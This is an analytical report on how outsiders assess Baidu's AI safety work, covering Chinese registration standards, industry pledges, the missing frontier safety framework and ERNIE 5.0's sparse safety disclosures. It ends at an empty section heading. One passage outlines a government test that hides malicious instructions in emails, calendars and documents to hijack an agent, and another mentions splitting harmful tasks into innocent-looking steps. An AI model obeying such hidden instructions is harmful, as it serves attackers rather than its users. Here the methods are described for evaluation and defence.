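# Outside assessments of Baidu's AI safety practices and transparency

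## Who assesses Baidu, and what they can see from outside

Baidu is a Beijing-based technology company that built its business on a search engine. It now also runs a cloud platform, a robotaxi service and a family of large language models called ERNIE (Wenxin in Chinese), and it was among the first Chinese companies to offer a chatbot to the public. Outside analysts have asked what Baidu does to stop its language models from causing serious harm, and how much of that work it makes public. Their answers are incomplete. A few analysts have looked at Baidu itself and more at Chinese developers as a group, while some of the best-known company ratings leave Baidu out.

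### Baidu and its models

Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after registering it under Chinese rules that were then about two weeks old. In March 2025, Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model that Fortune (2025) saw as an attempt to regain momentum against DeepSeek, a younger Chinese rival.

Baidu kept its leading models closed until June 2025, when it made ERNIE 4.5 open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Baidu did not release the weights of the next generation. Abdullahi (2025), in *Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 Takes Aim at OpenAI, Google*, described a November 2025 preview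 of ERNIE 5.0 that people could use only through ERNIE Bot and Baidu's cloud platform. The collections listed beside Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, include ERNIE 4.5 but neither 5.0 nor its successor, 5.1.

Baidu's newest models, as of December 2026, are open again. It released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 5 November and the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview on 24 November, the latter under a permissive licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the Base weights as a snapshot from the end of pre-training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after that stage, so a test of Base would show something about what the model can do but very little about how Baidu's finished products behave.

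Because ERNIE 4.5 and 5.5 Flash have open weights, researchers can test them on their own machines without asking Baidu. They can test ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 only through Baidu's services, where the company may filter answers or update the model between tests.

### Two meanings of safety

Much of the confusion about Chinese AI safety comes from vocabulary. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risks are the severe harms these models might cause, mainly help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over the AI.

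A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful or, as a separate question, whether it will help with it. A tester might check the model's ability by giving it a program with a hidden flaw and seeing whether it writes a working attack. The tester might check its willingness by sending it a few hundred requests for malware and counting how many it declines.

Baidu has not published a frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. For example, a company might commit that if a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until particular safeguards work.

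Content security is the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of a model's training data and answers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a company that reports progress on AI *anquan* could mean that it has worked on preventing bioweapons misuse, customer data leaks, or banned political speech. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, separated the two senses and found that the safety committees of several influential Chinese industry associations worked mainly on content and data security rather than on frontier risks.

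### What a Chinese registration tests

ERNIE Bot's registration is the closest thing Baidu has to an official safety check. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must first assess the service's security itself and submit the results. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then reviews the application and adds approved services to a public list. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* describes this as a formal registry system and counts the kinds of content that regulators seek to censor among the system's main concerns.

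The criteria for the assessment were published after ERNIE Bot came out. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee, published a technical document on the basic security of generative AI services. The government turned it into a national standard, in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu is listed among the standard's drafters, along with Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and several dozen other organisations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), so English readers can check what the standard requires of companies.

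Most of it concerns content. The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information

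Companies must screen their training data for the first four groups of risks and drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The reference method for testing the model uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which covers all 31 types of risk and is refreshed monthly. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs and history, to catch models that refuse any question about China.

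None of the 31 types mentions cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control, though some of the wording is broad enough to cover them. For example, a question about making a nerve agent could plausibly fall under "endangering national security" or harm to another person's health, if whoever wrote the question bank thought to include it. The standard also requires companies to inspect models for backdoors, audit their software for vulnerabilities and watch for malicious inputs, so the system is not only about censorship.

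Still, a pass reveals little about frontier risks, and not only because of the missing categories. The test samples a model's answers and doesn't measure its capabilities, so a model could be very good at finding software flaws and still give 2,000 acceptable answers about ethnic prejudice, trade secrets and the Communist Party. The 90% mark is also an average over the whole sample. The smaller risk types need only 20 questions each, about 1% of a minimum-sized bank, so as the rule is worded a model could fail every question of one such type and still pass, which may be tolerable for defamation but would not be for weapons.

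Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the Chinese rules slow down only developers who aim to make public-facing products. A company can train a powerful model and use it in-house without this assessment. The standard defines a service provider as someone offering generative AI through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc.", and it is unclear whether posting weights for download would count.

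Meta-Guide, a reference site, counted 1,183 approved services by the end of 2025, so approval does little to set Baidu apart. CSET's editors also question whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given that Chinese companies are racing to release models.

Chinese policy is changing, though. Issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that the chair of TC260's AI safety group called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting, in March 2026. Later issues covered a new version of the committee's governance framework and a regulator's warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biology, both in September 2026. If the registration test comes to cover those concerns, a future pass could be considerably stronger evidence of safety than ERNIE Bot's was.

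### Who has looked, and at whom

The best-known comparison of AI companies on safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies, and a panel of seven experts graded them. Three of the nine are Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, which now also goes by Z.ai. Baidu is not included, and it was not among the eight companies in the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

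The Institute explains how it chose companies but does not mention Baidu. It considered positions on Arena, a leaderboard of model quality, on 11 April 2026, continued investment in frontier systems, and regional balance. The most likely explanation for Baidu's absence is that ERNIE did not rank high enough. Baidu's management seemed to concede as much in August, when it said that ERNIE "will return" to the industry's top tier (TechNode, *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier*, 2026). But this explanation is an inference, and rank was not the only criterion. DeepSeek also had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Unlike Baidu, however, it was already included, and the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research.

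Government testers have also mostly assessed companies other than Baidu. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models in July 2025, all from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so even a company whose models were tested might not have a public score. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

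Baidu does appear in studies of Chinese industry. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted how often nine Chinese developers, including Baidu, publish safety test results. China Economic Review summarised the count in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers the national security risks of Chinese AI and includes Baidu among seven developers. Ranking Digital Rights also covers Baidu, but it scores large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression, not on frontier risks.

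| Assessment | Date | What it measures | Is Baidu included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | December 2025 | Company safety practices, graded by experts | No; eight other companies |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | The same, on 37 indicators | No; nine other companies, and no reason given for Baidu |
| CAICT model tests, described by ChinAI | July 2025 | Safety of 15 models | No; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu only |
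| CAISI assessment | 2026 | Capabilities, security and safeguards of one model | Not the subject; the model is Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
| *Red Lines* | June 2026 | National security risks of Chinese AI | Yes, one of seven developers |
| SemiAnalysis count, summarised by China Economic Review | October 2026 | Published safety results for each model release | Yes, one of nine developers |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Recurring | Policies on privacy and free expression | Yes |

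Much of what English-language readers can learn about Chinese AI safety comes through Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. It publishes yearly reports on the state of AI safety in China, writes the newsletter cited above and runs a platform that monitors frontier risks through its own tests of models. It says it is independent of governments and discloses that it earns consulting fees from companies. Those fees are a possible conflict of interest when Concordia assesses companies in the industry its clients come from, though they do not discredit its findings. Its staff read the Chinese documents and know the people who write them, advantages that few foreign raters can match.

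### How to read the gaps

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F overall and Zhipu a D- in July 2026, but its panel did not assess Baidu. The missing grade therefore doesn't show that Baidu did worse than DeepSeek or that it avoided DeepSeek's failings. Zhipu also put unpublished practices on the record by answering the Institute's questionnaire, an opportunity that companies outside the index don't have.

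A lack of disclosure also needs cautious interpretation when someone has examined the company. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 Chinese model releases it reviewed, but the companies could have run tests in private. Baidu, for example, could not have registered ERNIE Bot without a security assessment, so some testing took place, but the public can see only that the service is on the list, not how it scored. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell "poor transparency" from poor practice, even at the companies it does grade. Missing documents are good evidence that a company is not open, but much weaker evidence that it does little safety work. They are still some evidence of the latter, because a company with strong results has some incentive to publish them.

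Readers may wrongly attribute some findings about Chinese developers to Baidu. *Red Lines* counts Baidu among the seven developers whose systems it considers a threat, but its figure on the behaviour of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, covers only DeepSeek. Baidu's ERNIE might do better or worse on the same test. The SemiAnalysis total pools nine companies, so readers cannot work out Baidu's share from it.

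## Safety commitments and the missing frontier safety framework

Baidu has signed the main Chinese pledge on AI safety but not the international pledge that commits companies to publish a frontier safety framework. It has no known framework of its own.

| Pledge | Has Baidu signed? | What signatories promise | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Joined in 2018, left in 2020 | Membership of a consortium on safe and socially useful AI | Nobody; it is a membership body |
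| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | No | To publish a framework for severe risks | Outside raters only |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Yes, one of 17 companies | Safety teams, red-teaming, data and infrastructure security, openness, research | CAICT collects reports; nothing is binding |
| Restated commitments, July 2025 | Apparently, as an earlier signatory | The same, plus work on misuse and international cooperation | CAICT plans disclosure and testing |
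| Agent-safety commitments, February 2026 | Unknown; 13 companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pact on AI agents and personal data, July 2026 | Yes, one of 31 companies | Proper handling of personal data by AI agents | The industry itself |

### What Baidu has promised

Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an American-led consortium, in October 2018, according to *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018). Wired reported in 2020 that Baidu had left, so its membership ended well before ERNIE Bot came out.

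The Seoul commitments bear most directly on frontier risks. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in May 2024 and promised to publish frameworks for measuring their models' risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Two Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later, but Baidu did not. Singer (2025) notes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Baidu turned down an invitation.

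Baidu's most substantial promise dates from December 2024, when it joined Zhipu, DeepSeek and 14 other companies in a pledge launched by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. Under the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), signatories agree to:

- appoint a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, and set "realistic safety risk baselines"
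- red-team their models before releasing or updating them
- guard training data against tampering and restrict access to users' data
- test their infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents
- disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks
- research the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings

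A company could keep all six promises, and do a good deal of safety work, without examining frontier risks. The testing clause singles out performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The text doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks carried out with a model's help, and its closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements" in the research clause. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

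Analysts disagree about how closely the pledge resembles the Seoul commitments. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, and took this as a sign that Chinese and Western companies were converging. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses the same pledge as an example of "imagined convergence". The two texts share procedures, but Singer also points out that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and on what a company does when it reaches them. Baidu hasn't made these commitments, which are the ones that matter for frontier risks.

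Signatories have faced little checking. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia read this as a sign that CAICT was serious, but noted that nothing in the pledge was binding. The published result was a website with short summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found too generic to reveal much about any single company. If Baidu reported anything to CAICT, it is not public in any useful detail.

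The website accompanied a restatement of the pledge at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, published the full text. Under the new version, signatories are to assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", which it does not define. It also adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation. CAICT planned to use disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice, though it usually anonymises its test results.

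It is less clear who endorsed the restatement. Concordia counted five new signatories alongside the original 17, which would include both Baidu and DeepSeek, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. The published text has no list of signatories, and a network of research institutions launched it, so the original companies may have stayed listed on the website without endorsing the new wording. It is therefore uncertain whether Baidu, which signed the 2024 version, also signed the 2025 one.

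Two later pledges concern AI agents. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies signed agent-safety commitments in early February 2026 but does not name them, so Baidu may or may not be one. Baidu was among the first signatories of a July 2026 pact on how agents collect and use personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The pact does not address what an attacker might do with an agent.

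### What a framework would add

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine recurring elements. The pledge Baidu signed in 2024 contains only weak equivalents of most of them.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | Closest promise in Baidu's 2024 pledge |
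|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| Security for model weights | 11 | General infrastructure security; no mention of weights |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source work |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | None |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | None |
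| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Red-teaming, with no standard for thoroughness |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Before release or update |
| Accountability | 12 | A designated leader, and oversight by "all stakeholders" |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | A general promise to keep improving |

OpenAI's framework shows how the elements work together. A model reaches one threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher threshold covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and these models require safeguards during development as well. Outsiders can argue about what "sufficiently" means, but they can at least ask whether a given model reached a threshold and what OpenAI then did. Baidu's "realistic"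 baselines don't allow a comparable check.

Neither Baidu nor any other Chinese company is among the twelve that METR lists as having published a frontier safety framework. There are no known reports of Baidu publishing one in 2026, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence than METR's list.

Baidu could base a frontier safety framework on a Chinese example. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a framework it wrote with Concordia AI for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers. The accompanying technical report gives the results of testing 18 models against these red lines and indicators.

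### How good the published frameworks are

Having a framework does not guarantee that it is good. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

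A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who verifies them, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. Much of what is missing from one company's framework already exists in another's, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

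All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies often qualified their most important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider". Some also weakened their commitments when revising them, without a clear justification.

These percentages measure only written commitments, and Baidu has no document to score.

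### Grades for other companies

The AI Safety Index assesses more than safety frameworks. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains and sent companies a 35-question survey. Its experts graded the domains they knew best against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It also gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices.

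The table gives the overall grade and the grades for three of the six domains. The risk assessment domain covers the tests a company runs, and the current harms domain relies heavily on its models' results on safety benchmarks.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
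| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |
| Baidu | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

The Institute urged four of these companies, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish a full framework. All four received an F for risk assessment, while the five companies with published frameworks did better. This is some evidence that companies with frameworks are more likely to do real testing, though the panel could mostly see only the testing that companies had disclosed. The pattern is much weaker for current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher than Meta and xAI, so a company without a framework can evidently still release models that behave tolerably on standard tests.

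Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and Baidu did not, but more than two years later neither had published a framework. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their pledge. The panel found Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers, but it harshly criticized all three Chinese companies for relying on government guidance, which it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

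### What Baidu's Chinese peers did in 2026

Zhipu has since delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, its August 2026 model, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay resembles what a framework would prescribe, and it is a significant precaution for an open-weight developer because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high.

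In October, Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok owner ByteDance, announced a department for alignment and "preparedness". Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) describes a remit that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as more open cooperation with outside evaluators. The department absorbed an existing responsible-AI team, and AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that it was recruiting ten researchers. It will be the first department of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). It is separate from the company-level data and safety department that TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) covered two months earlier.

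No comparable step by Baidu is publicly known. Baidu promised in 2024 to have a safety team, and it may well have one. But a ByteDance subsidiary signed the same pledge, and ByteDance took almost two years to set up a department explicitly responsible for weapons risks. Baidu's signature alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone there works on those risks.

### Does a missing framework mean weak risk management?

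It is tempting to go straight from "Baidu has no published framework" to "Baidu manages frontier risks badly". Spelled out, the inference looks something like this:

1. A developer that manages frontier risks well decides in advance which capabilities to test for, what result would be dangerous and what it will then do.
2. A developer that has decided these things usually publishes them.
3. Baidu has not published them.
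4. So Baidu has probably not decided them, and probably manages frontier risks badly.

The claim about Baidu is fairly secure. The GLM-5.3 delay is some evidence against the general claims, because Zhipu either had an unpublished internal rule or made a sensible decision without one. Still, setting a rule in advance seems clearly better, because a company that waits for the test results can talk itself into a release it has already paid for.

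The claim about publishing is the weakest part of the argument, at least for a Chinese company. Several Western developers published frameworks voluntarily from 2023 onwards, but they now also have legal reasons to have one. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to supply one to regulators. China's registration system focuses on content and has no such rule.

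How much a missing framework reveals about a company depends on how often well-managed and badly managed companies publish one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks a company has a 50% chance of managing frontier risks well. If 90% of companies that manage them well publish a framework and 30% of those that manage them badly do, finding no framework should cut that estimate to about 13%. If the rates in China are only 20% and 5%, it should cut the estimate only to about 46%. The second case seems closer to Baidu's situation, given that even Zhipu, which had promised a framework, didn't publish one.

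Chinese law is therefore a reasonable explanation for the missing document, but it doesn't show that Baidu does the underlying safety work in private. If anything, a company that isn't required to do such work has less reason to do it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that regulators still focus on content. These findings are a better reason to doubt that Baidu does this work than the missing framework is. But they describe Chinese labs in general, and Baidu could be an exception.

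Several people who spoke to the Asia Society also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with less capacity for safety testing. This may well be true and would explain weak testing, but the testing would still be weak. The limits can't explain the lack of a written policy, since a company needs almost no computing power to decide what would make it delay a release.

The remaining reply is that Western frameworks are also weak. The 18% median supports this, as does the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach a red line. The gap between Baidu and these companies is probably smaller than a yes-or-no comparison suggests. But critics could show these changes only because the companies had published their pledges, whereas outsiders would not know if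 Baidu relaxed any internal rules it has.

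## Published safety tests and safety research

A company can publish safety test results without having a framework. Outsiders can then see how a particular model behaved, even if they don't know what the company would have done about a bad score. Chinese developers rarely publish such results, and Baidu disclosed very little about safety in its technical report on ERNIE 5.0.

### How often Chinese developers publish results

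The SemiAnalysis count covers 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Of these, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, according to China Economic Review, which summarised a Reuters report on the study. The results for nine models (1.1% of the 857) were available at or before launch, and the other 22 came out later. Late results are least useful for open-weight models, because people may have downloaded the weights before the results were published.

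Thirteen releases are in neither the group of 31 with results nor the group of 813 with no disclosure. Their developers presumably disclosed something about safety, perhaps a description of safety training or a score for a whole family of models, but no result for the specific model. Baidu's share of either of those groups is unknown.

The 3.6% figure also depends on what counts as a release. The total averages about 95 releases per company, which is hard to explain unless SemiAnalysis counted many variants of the same model separately. TechNode (2025) reported that Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 as ten models, ranging from 0.3 billion to 424 billion parameters. Baidu's page for one of them, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B*, distinguishes two file formats, one for Baidu's own PaddlePaddle software and one for the more widely used PyTorch. ERNIE 4.5 could therefore count as one release, ten, or as many as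 twenty, depending on the counting rule.

Counting each family once gives a rough range for the share of families with a disclosed result, assuming that all families are the same size and that a result for any member counts for the whole family. The share is lowest if the 31 results fall in as few families as possible and highest if each falls in a different family.

| Variants per family | Number of families | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
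|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as reported) | 857 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 286 | 3.8% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 171 | 4.1% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.7% | 36.0% |

These numbers are only illustrative because real families vary in size, but counting by family could make the record look several times better. The improvement would be smaller for results available at launch, which would cover at most about 10% of families, even with ten variants in each.

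But counting by family is probably too generous. Two file formats of the same model shouldn't count twice, but a model with 424 billion parameters can do things that one with 0.3 billion can't, and a test of one is poor evidence about the other. ERNIE 5.0 makes it harder to decide what counts as a separate model, because a single training run produces both the full model and smaller versions that leave out some of its layers or components. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller version that keeps nearly full performance with 35.8% of the parameters. A smaller version could keep the full model's abilities but stop refusing some of the requests the full model refuses, and only a separate test would reveal this.

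Besides possible private testing, there are two other reasons to treat the 3.6% figure with caution. It averages over nearly six years, including a period before public chatbots, so the share for recent models could be higher. China Economic Review also gives no matching figure for American companies, which release many variants too and would probably score well below 100% on the same count. The study is good evidence that Chinese developers seldom publish safety results, but it doesn't measure how far they are behind others.

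### What Baidu disclosed about ERNIE 5.0

Baidu's technical report on ERNIE 5.0 is dated 4 February 2026, about three months after the model's preview. It describes the model's design and training in detail, but its table of contents lists no section on safety. The chapters on training and on text, image and audio tests cover safety only in one sentence on data filtering and one row in a table of audio results.

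Baidu says automated filters removed "low-quality and unsafe content" from the pre-training data, but it doesn't define "unsafe". Readers therefore can't tell whether Baidu only did the data screening that Chinese registration already requires or also removed material on making weapons. Removing that material would matter much more for frontier risks.

The audio result is a score on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly harmful requests that researchers published in 2023. VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, includes spoken versions of these requests and measures the share that a model refuses to answer. ERNIE 5.0 refused 99.23% of them.

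| Model | AdvBench score in Baidu's audio tests |
|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 100.00% |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.30% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 99.23% |
| **ERNIE 5.0** | **99.23%** |
| ERNIE 5.0-Base | 98.65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.46% |

ERNIE 5.0's AdvBench score is high, but every model in the comparison did about as well. If Baidu used all 520 requests, ERNIE 5.0 failed to refuse four of them and Gemini 3 Pro eight, a difference too small to mean much. The requests are also blunt, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help when someone disguises a harmful purpose or splits the task into innocent-looking steps. The test also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests, which the Chinese registration test checks for. Baidu's commentary on the audio results doesn't mention the AdvBench score.

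ERNIE 5.0-Base declined all but about seven requests, even though it had not yet gone through post-training, when most refusal training happens. Baidu does not explain why. The pre-training data may have included many examples of chatbots refusing requests, or the scoring method may have counted some confused answers as refusals.

The chapter on post-training explains how Baidu rewarded ERNIE 5.0 for good reasoning, for completing tasks as an agent and for following instructions, but it doesn't describe refusal training or red-teaming. The word "safe" there refers to a model that settles too early on a cautious way of solving problems. Baidu says ERNIE 5.0 went through the same post-training stages as ERNIE 4.5, so the earlier model's documentation may include some of the missing information.

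The benchmarks listed in ERNIE 5.0's technical report include no test of dangerous capabilities, though the model is capable enough for such tests to matter. By Baidu's own measurements, it scored 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, against 85.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It was weaker at programming, scoring 76.2% on LiveCodeBench against GPT-5's 81.7%. Neither benchmark measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer, but a developer whose model matches GPT-5 on graduate-level science has good reason to check.

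In December 2024 Baidu promised to tell the public about its models' abilities, limits and risks. The technical report covers abilities at length, with 21 rows of results for text and 22 for understanding images and video. It also reports a limit, a "moderate gap" behind models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests. It has much less on risks. The pledge doesn't specify where companies should disclose risks, so Baidu could have disclosed them elsewhere, but a technical report is the obvious place to look.

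Baidu published six results for ERNIE 5.0 as an AI agent, on jobs such as customer service, web browsing and editing spreadsheets. They measure whether the model completes its task, but not whether an attacker can take it over. Zhipu similarly reported no results on agent security for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

In its own test of GLM-5.2, CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, then checked whether the model carried out any of four tasks set by the attacker. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, the testers found which of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. Choosing the best attack makes the test more realistic because a real attacker would also keep whatever worked. Because the attacks are public, Baidu could run a similar test on ERNIE and publish the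 score.

### Baidu's place in Chinese safety research

The 2024 edition of Concordia AI's yearly report on the state of AI safety in China mentions an article by Baidu's security team on red-teaming. The article shows that Baidu had staff working on red-teaming in the year it signed the industry pledge, but it is mostly about content security, so it reveals little about whether they looked for frontier risks.

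The same edition described companies' internal work on AI ethics as largely a black box. The ERNIE 5.0 technical report, published about two years later, discloses little about this work at Baidu.

Concordia also identifies the "key" groups in Chinese frontier safety research. In the 2024 edition, a group qualified if it had a senior author with at least three papers on frontier safety. It is unclear whether any Baidu team has met this standard in any edition.

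The rule is sensible for finding professors who work steadily on the subject, but it suits companies less well. A company where ten researchers had each led two safety papers would not qualify, while a university group with one professor and three papers would. If company staff write a paper with a university, the professor may well be the senior author, in which case the university group gets the credit. Companies also publish some work under a collective name. Baidu credits the ERNIE 5.0 technical report to the "ERNIE Team", and if it published a safety paper the same way, someone counting senior authors might not know whom to count.

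A count of papers also leaves out unpublished work, which could be most of what a company does. A team that spends its year attacking ERNIE before each release may reduce risk more than one that publishes three papers about other developers' models. A count can also overstate Baidu's safety work, because a paper by its staff on a new safety technique wouldn't show that Baidu uses the technique in ERNIE. Counting every paper with at least one Baidu author would give a fairer picture of the company's published research.

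Chinese safety research as a whole is growing. Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up nearly 60% from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), though comparing two months is weak evidence of a trend. The research groups are concentrated at universities, so the growth reveals little about Baidu. Baidu's engineers can use what universities publish, but a university can't test an unreleased ERNIE model unless Baidu gives it access.

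### An older record on privacy and free expression

Ranking Digital Rights rated Baidu's openness before ERNIE Bot existed, in its 2017 Corporate Accountability Index and its 2022 Big Tech Scorecard. The group looks, for example, at whether a company tells users what data it collects, and at how the company responds to government requests to remove content or hand over someone's data.

These scores are useful as history, but they don't measure AI safety. A company could explain exactly how it handles search records without ever testing whether its language model can help someone make a nerve agent, and a company with a poor privacy policy could publish excellent safety tests. Privacy and AI safety overlap when a chatbot stores conversations or an AI agent reads someone's email, but not on weapons or loss of control.

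Chinese secrecy rules limit what Baidu can reveal about government demands, so a poor score on that subject partly reflects the law. The law is a much less plausible explanation for a missing refusal rate, since Chinese developers have published safety results for at least 31 models. Baidu published one for ERNIE 5.0, though only in a table of audio tests and without comment.

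## How ERNIE models do when outsiders test them

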